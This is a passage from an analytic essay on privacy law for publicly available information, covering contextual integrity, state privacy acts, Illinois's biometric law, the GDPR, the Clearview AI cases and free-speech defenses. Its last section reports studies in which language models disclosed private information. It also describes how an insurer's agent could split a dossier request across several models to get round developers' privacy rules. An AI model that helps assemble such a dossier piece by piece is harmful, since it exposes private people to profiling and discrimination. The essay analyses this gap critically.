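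This reading would also restrict some precise queries. If the police asked for phones present at three demonstrations where people had blocked a road, the filter would work as well as it does for three robberies, and it would give them a list of committed protesters. Bambauer's restriction to serious crimes would stop that query, but judges would have to decide which crimes are serious enough, and investigators of stolen bicycles and minor frauds could not use the tool.

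## Rules for companies that collect public information

A ruling that police need no warrant to collect information does not give companies permission to collect it, because the constitutional limit on police never applied to companies. The ruling therefore does not support the argument's sixth premise, that anyone may do what police may do without a warrant. Whether a life insurer may compile a file on Judith Kemp depends on privacy statutes, consumer law and tort law.

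A company can be liable even for watching someone in public. Ralph Nader, a critic of unsafe cars, accused General Motors of sending agents to follow and harass him. In *Nader v. General Motors Corp.* (1970), New York's highest court said that people normally can't sue over being observed in a public place. But it said Nader could sue if the surveillance was overzealous enough, for instance if an agent had stood close enough to him in a bank to see which bills he was withdrawing.

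Federal law also restricts some uses of public facts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers firms that assemble information about people for decisions on insurance, credit or jobs, even if every item was public. In 2012 Spokeo, which built profiles partly from social media, paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had marketed them to employers without following the Act. If Kemp's insurer bought such a profile and charged her more because of it, the insurer would have to tell her, and she could dispute any errors. But the Act mostly doesn't apply if the insurer's own staff compile the profile.

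### Practical obscurity

To go further, lawmakers need a reason to protect facts that anyone can see. One possible reason is practical obscurity, which means that information is public but so scattered or hard to find that few people will ever see it.

The idea entered American law through *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for its rap sheets, or compiled criminal histories, on four brothers named Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defense contracts with a corrupt congressman's help. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Out of sight, out of bounds* recounts that the FBI released the files of the three dead brothers but withheld the rap sheet of Charles, the only survivor. MTSU's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* notes that the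 correspondent could have got arrest information at local courthouses.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the FBI. Justice John Paul Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations nationwide and a computerized summary in one place. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the ruling "strikingly broad" because it covered rap sheets in general, not only Medico's.

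By 1989, a computer had already removed the effort of compiling the record, since the FBI had it on file. The Court treated this as a reason to protect the compilation. That counts against the objection that obscurity is only a matter of effort, and that the posts by "latefrost" are no longer obscure if AI can find and connect them all for a few dollars.

Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman made the idea more precise in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013) by proposing four factors: whether a search will find the information, whether anyone may open it, whether it identifies the person, and whether a reader would understand what it means. Kemp's complaint about her sweet peas was easy to find and open. It was obscure because it did not include her name and because few gardeners would connect a missing scent with Parkinson's disease, two protections that deanonymization and inference remove.

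The 1989 decision would not help her against an insurer. It interpreted the Freedom of Information Act, which determines what federal agencies must release, and it did not stop a reporter from going to the courthouses and compiling Medico's record himself.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gives a different reason for protecting visible facts. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people mainly want information about them to flow appropriately, rather than to keep it secret or control it. Her theory, contextual integrity, judges each flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) concluded that surveillance in public can violate a right to privacy.

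The theory describes a flow of information by five features. Kemp's complaint about the sweet peas shows how all five can change while the words stay the same.

| Feature | On the gardening forum | In the insurer's file |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Kemp, as "latefrost" | Software that copies the forum |
| Recipient | Other gardeners | A life insurer |
| Subject | An unnamed gardener | Judith Kemp of Dayton |
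| Type of information | A problem with flowers | A symptom of an illness |
| Transmission principle (the norm governing the transfer) | She offers it freely, to get advice | The insurer takes it without telling her, to set a price |

An analyst then compares the new flow with the norms of the original setting, or of the closest familiar one if the technology is new. If the flow departs from those norms, it is suspect, and she next asks whether it serves the purposes of the setting, or broader values such as fairness and liberty, well enough to be justified. The insurer's file clearly departs from the norms, but the insurer could argue that accurate prices are fair to its other customers, who would otherwise pay for the illnesses that applicants hide.

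The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), argues that this is far too vague for courts. Judges would have to weigh democracy, efficiency, security and other contested values, which the theory does not rank. They would also have to decide which setting applies. Nissenbaum has compared a search engine to a public library, whose staff would not normally pass on someone's reading history, but Google could reply that its users are customers. Kemp's insurer could describe the setting, as accurately as she does, as an application for life insurance, where people are expected to disclose their illnesses.

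Diamantis expects corporations to win most of these disputes over time, even before neutral judges, because they have more money and appear in court more often. Their victories would also last longer, since a practice that survives a lawsuit becomes normal and judges applying the theory then measure the next practice against it.

Defenders can reply that researchers can measure norms. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin have surveyed people about public records and about location data collected in public, in studies listed in the Trustworthy AI 2025 lecture slides *Contextual Integrity*. Diamantis himself notes that their respondents' judgments were highly sensitive to context. Nissenbaum has also been modest about what the theory can do, saying in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* that she aims less to lay down explicit rules than to offer a rationale for them.

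This reply succeeds if legislators use contextual integrity as a guide, because they can study a setting and then write a definite rule for it. It is less convincing if judges must apply the theory case by case. Surveys also don't resolve the point about lasting victories, because people's expectations would change along with corporate practice.

### State privacy acts

Most American legislatures have not accepted either idea. About twenty states have passed general consumer privacy acts since 2018, and these typically exempt publicly available information. Virginia's exemption covers anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made available to the public through widely distributed media or by the consumer, unless she restricted it to a specific audience. If Kemp lived in Virginia, her forum posts would probably be exempt.

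Kemp's diagnosis is a harder case because nobody has published it. Virginia's act requires consent to process data revealing a health diagnosis, and she could argue that this includes a diagnosis a company has inferred. But she could not use that argument against her insurer, because the act also exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law, including insurance companies.

California has dealt with inferences more directly. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business what personal information it has collected about them. The state's attorney general and his deputy concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) that this includes the business's own inferences, if it drew them from the kinds of information listed in the act and used them to build a profile of the consumer. Labeling a customer a likely voter counts as building a profile, but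 looking up her full postal code to deliver a parcel and then deleting it does not.

The opinion applies this rule even to inferences from public records, so a business must disclose what it concluded from the records but need not disclose the records. When the opinion was issued, the act's exemption for public information covered only government records. Since 2023 it has also covered information that consumers or widely distributed media have lawfully made public, so a company could now argue that an inference from open forum posts falls outside the act. The opinion's reasoning suggests otherwise, because it treats an inference as a new piece of information. California's courts give such opinions considerable weight but do not have to follow them.

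Under the opinion, a business must disclose whatever it has collected *about* a consumer, including its own conclusions, but the act's right to deletion covers only what the business has collected *from* her. She may therefore be able to learn that a company thinks she is ill without being able to make it delete that conclusion. California's Delete Act partly addresses this for data brokers, which since August 2026 have had to act on deletion requests that residents make through a single state website.

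The right to know is still valuable to someone like the healthy woman who an insurer wrongly believed had Parkinson's, because she could not begin to correct the mistake until she learned of it.

### Face templates in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 requires a private company to get a person's written permission before it collects a scan of her face geometry. The act excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, but courts have repeatedly held that it covers face templates, the sets of measurements that software extracts from photographs. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

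If Kemp lived in Illinois, anyone could look at her photo in her friend's wedding album, but a company would need her written permission to turn her face into a template. This distinction resembles the one in *Hicks* between reading an exposed serial number and turning the equipment over to find one. The complaint about vagueness does not apply to this rule, because a judge only has to decide whether the company measured her face and whether she agreed in writing.

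The rule is clear but narrow. BIPA expressly excludes writing samples, so it would not stop a company from measuring how much Kemp's handwriting has shrunk. It also does not mention how someone holds her arm.

Breaking the act has also become less expensive. The legislature amended it in 2024 so that a person can recover only once, not once for every scan. In 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change retroactively, and experts expect smaller settlements as a result, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). But courts have not narrowed the act in every respect. In a suit against Apple over templates that its Photos app makes from users' pictures, a judge held on September 30 that encrypted cloud data still counts as Apple's under the act, though the judge removed one of three groups of plaintiffs from the case, according to Rijo (2026) in *Apple loses bid to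 end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*.

### Public data in Europe

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about an identifiable person as personal data even if she has posted it publicly. A company that collects it from the web needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs hers, and must generally tell her that it has the data.

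The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation. A company may not process these data unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public." It would not cover Kemp's illness, because she has made her sweet peas public but not the illness itself.

The EU's Court of Justice has held that the stricter rules also cover sensitive facts that someone could infer. Its 2022 decision in case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online. A declaration could include the name of the official's spouse or partner, from which a reader could often work out the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data because it could reveal that trait through an "intellectual operation involving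 comparison or deduction."

This is close to the rule that no American court has adopted for the Fourth Amendment. It largely contradicts the argument's fourth premise, that whatever follows from lawfully gained facts is itself lawfully gained. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), the Court added that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though a customer may be buying for someone else. A company that thinks Kemp probably has Parkinson's could not avoid the rule by saying it isn't sure.

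If every fact that supports a sensitive inference is itself sensitive, as the broad reading implies, a company could hardly publish a staff directory. A surname can suggest a religion, and a photograph can show a wheelchair or a headscarf. A draft reform that leaked from the European Commission in November 2025 would have limited the special protection to data that reveal a trait directly, but the Commission dropped this from the version it proposed. A better limit would depend on whether a company is trying to learn the trait or can expect others to, which would cover the insurer but not the staff directory.

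Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Copying a gardening forum to look for signs of illness in its members falls under the GDPR but not this ban.

### Clearview AI in four legal systems

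Clearview AI, the American company behind the face match in *Ohio v. Tolbert*, has tested all these rules. It copies photographs from public websites, turns each face into a template, and lets customers search the collection with a picture of a stranger. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) puts the collection at more than 60 billion images. The results link to the pages where the photographs appeared, so they can reveal a person's name, friends, politics and religion.

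In the United States, Clearview's legal trouble has come mostly from Illinois, where it settled a BIPA suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in 2022. A permanent injunction now bars it from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. Since 2022 or earlier, it has sold only to government agencies and their contractors. This is the reverse of the sixth premise, because the police may search Clearview's database for a shoplifter but the shop he stole from may not.

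People outside Illinois have weaker claims. Judge David Hamilton's 2026 opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago, *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, describes a proposed settlement of several class actions. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it had offered the people in its database a 23% stake in its future value. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one.

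The court rejected the settlement on July 13, 2026, because nobody had represented the people who would get only one share. But it did not object that the deal put no new limits on Clearview's business. It called the nationwide claim of unjust enrichment "speculative", noting that Clearview had not hacked or tricked anyone and had only scraped and analyzed photographs that were already public. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that brought the appeal, had objected that the deal would in effect make the victims endorse the conduct they were suing over. Under the deal, the victims would have profited if Clearview's collection became more valuable.

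Canadian regulators rejected Clearview's defense that the photographs were public. In a joint investigation, they found that the exception for "publicly available" information is narrow and does not necessarily cover what people put online, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains. They also thought no reasonable person would consider Clearview's purposes appropriate. British Columbia's commissioner then ordered the company to stop collecting facial data from people in the province.

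On February 18, 2026, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, the province's highest court, dismissed Clearview's appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. According to the law firm Osler, the court held that Clearview's online activities still had a real and substantial connection to the province, even though the company had stopped marketing there. Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case, and the docket in *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* shows both sides filing arguments on that request into June.

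In the UK, the dispute is about whether the law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal set the fine aside in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 on three of four grounds, as the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports.

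UK law covers a foreign company if its work relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the country. The higher tribunal held that monitoring does not require a human observer. It compared Clearview to a security camera, which monitors people as soon as it starts recording, even if nobody ever watches the footage. American judges have usually been more reluctant to find an invasion of privacy when nobody has looked at the information. In *Karo*, for example, the Supreme Court distinguished potential from actual invasions of privacy.

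The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on October 19–21, 2026. Clearview argues that it does not monitor behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also claims that work for foreign governments falls outside the UK's rules. The charity Privacy International answers that only states can claim such an exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The charity has the better argument, because otherwise any data broker could avoid the law by choosing foreign governments as its customers.

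In the EU, regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They also ordered it to stop collecting images of residents' faces or to delete them. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, saying that Clearview had ignored the regulators.

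| Place | Did it help Clearview that the photographs were public? | What Clearview faces | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, except in Illinois | Limits on access for private customers | Class-action settlement back before the trial court |
| British Columbia | No | Order to stop collecting | Clearview seeks a further appeal |
| United Kingdom | No, but it disputes whether the law applies | £7.5 million fine and an order to delete | Court of Appeal heard the case in October |
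| European Union | No | Fines of more than €90 million and orders to delete | Regulators have struggled to enforce them |

Europe's stricter law has had less effect on Clearview than a narrower Illinois act. European regulators rejected nearly everything Clearview does but have had little power to enforce their decisions against an American company. The Illinois act shut Clearview out of most of the private market because people could sue in American courts, which the company could not ignore.

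### The free-speech defense

Clearview's defenders argue that laws like BIPA violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They start from the right to state true facts. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had named a rape victim after finding her name in a report that police left in their press room. The Supreme Court held that she could not collect damages. A state can rarely punish someone for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance, even if the state should have kept it secret.

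The right to speak would be of little use without a right to learn. A reporter who may publish a pattern of police shootings must be free to collect the reports, put them in a database and analyze them. Jane Bambauer defended this kind of work in *Is Data Speech?* (2014), arguing that the First Amendment should protect gathering data because the amendment protects the knowledge that data produce. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech."

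An inference is even closer to thought. If a woman may look at two photographs and conclude that they show the same man, it is hard to see why the state may forbid her to use a computer to do so. Eugene Volokh objected in a 2000 article that a right to information privacy amounts to a right to stop other people from speaking about you. A government that can decide which true conclusions people may draw could easily use that power to protect itself.

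The freedom to collect public information and draw inferences from it matters most to people who investigate the powerful. Volunteers have identified soldiers and rioters from public photographs, and researchers have exposed discrimination by combining public records. Practical obscurity, the privacy that comes from records being scattered and hard to find, protected Charles Medico, whose family's company was suspected of corrupt dealings with a congressman. Large companies can buy data or get customers to consent in the small print, so a ban on collecting public information would hurt a local newspaper more than it would hurt Google.

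In 2025, an Alberta judge accepted much of this reasoning in Clearview's challenge to the province's order. He held that Alberta's exception for publicly available information was so narrow that it violated the Canadian constitution's guarantee of free expression, because even an ordinary search engine would need everyone's consent. An earlier bulletin, cited in the law firm BLG's *Beyond BC*, says the judgment "opens the door" to legitimizing scraping and AI training. A company in Alberta must still have a reasonable purpose.

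The defense is persuasive against any general ban on collecting or analyzing public facts, but weaker against rules for particular uses. An insurer that raises Kemp's premium is setting a price, and the First Amendment does not protect a price from regulation merely because the insurer reached it by thinking. Her school likewise cannot defend disability discrimination by saying it inferred the disability from public posts. *Sorrell* is also limited, because Vermont had singled out drug marketers while letting many others use the same prescription records, and the Court suggested that a more consistent privacy law would be a different case.

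BIPA falls between these examples, since it restricts an early step in analysis but leaves everyone free to view, publish and discuss the photographs. In 2021 the Illinois judge in the ACLU's suit accepted that Clearview's work had some First Amendment protection, but held that the state could still require consent. Requiring consent seems right for a company that makes face templates of billions of strangers. It is less clearly right for a reporter trying to identify one police officer in a video of a beating, and legislatures that copy BIPA should consider an exception for this kind of reporting.

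### Rules that developers set for their models

AI developers also decide what their own models may do with public information. In the first version of its Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI barred models from providing private or sensitive information about people even if it was available somewhere online. By 2025 OpenAI had adopted a more flexible approach, close to contextual integrity. Models could share personal information, such as an official's work phone number, where the context made it appropriate. They were to be cautious with requests to compile a comprehensive dossier on a private individual or to monitor a person's location without clear consent, and to refuse requests that would violate reasonable expectations of privacy. That wording predates OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the document.

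Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, leaves more to Claude's judgment. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh, alongside access to information. It also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Of a thousand people asking for everything about Judith Kemp, most might be old friends or parents of her pupils, but a few could be stalkers. Claude might help find her school's web page but not connect her to "latefrost."

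The constitution's firmest privacy rule is that Claude should not help a business customer illegally collect data from users of the customer's product, even if instructed to. Kemp is not a user when an insurer asks about her, so her privacy depends on Claude's general weighing of values. An insurer could give a plausible reason for its request, and Claude usually cannot check whether it is true.

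Tests suggest that models follow such rules unevenly. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues tested models with questions based on contextual integrity. GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in settings where people would not, and ChatGPT did so 57% of the time. Those models are old, and the test covered secrets the models had been told, not dossiers compiled from the web.

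The more recent experiments on identifying people are closer to Kemp's case. The models that Wen and Li tested named far fewer people when told to protect privacy. This suggests they can recognize much of what they should withhold, but they didn't reliably withhold it without that instruction. The experiments aren't an exact test of the developers' rules, because a model might reasonably treat the people involved as more public than a music teacher.

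It is also hard to write a rule that covers a dossier requested in pieces. An insurer's agent could ask one model to compare two handwriting samples, another to find accounts that mention Dayton and sweet peas, and a third to list the early signs of Parkinson's. Each request is harmless alone, and no model would have the whole file. Kemp could not sue the insurer for evading a developer's rules this way, and she would probably never learn about it.
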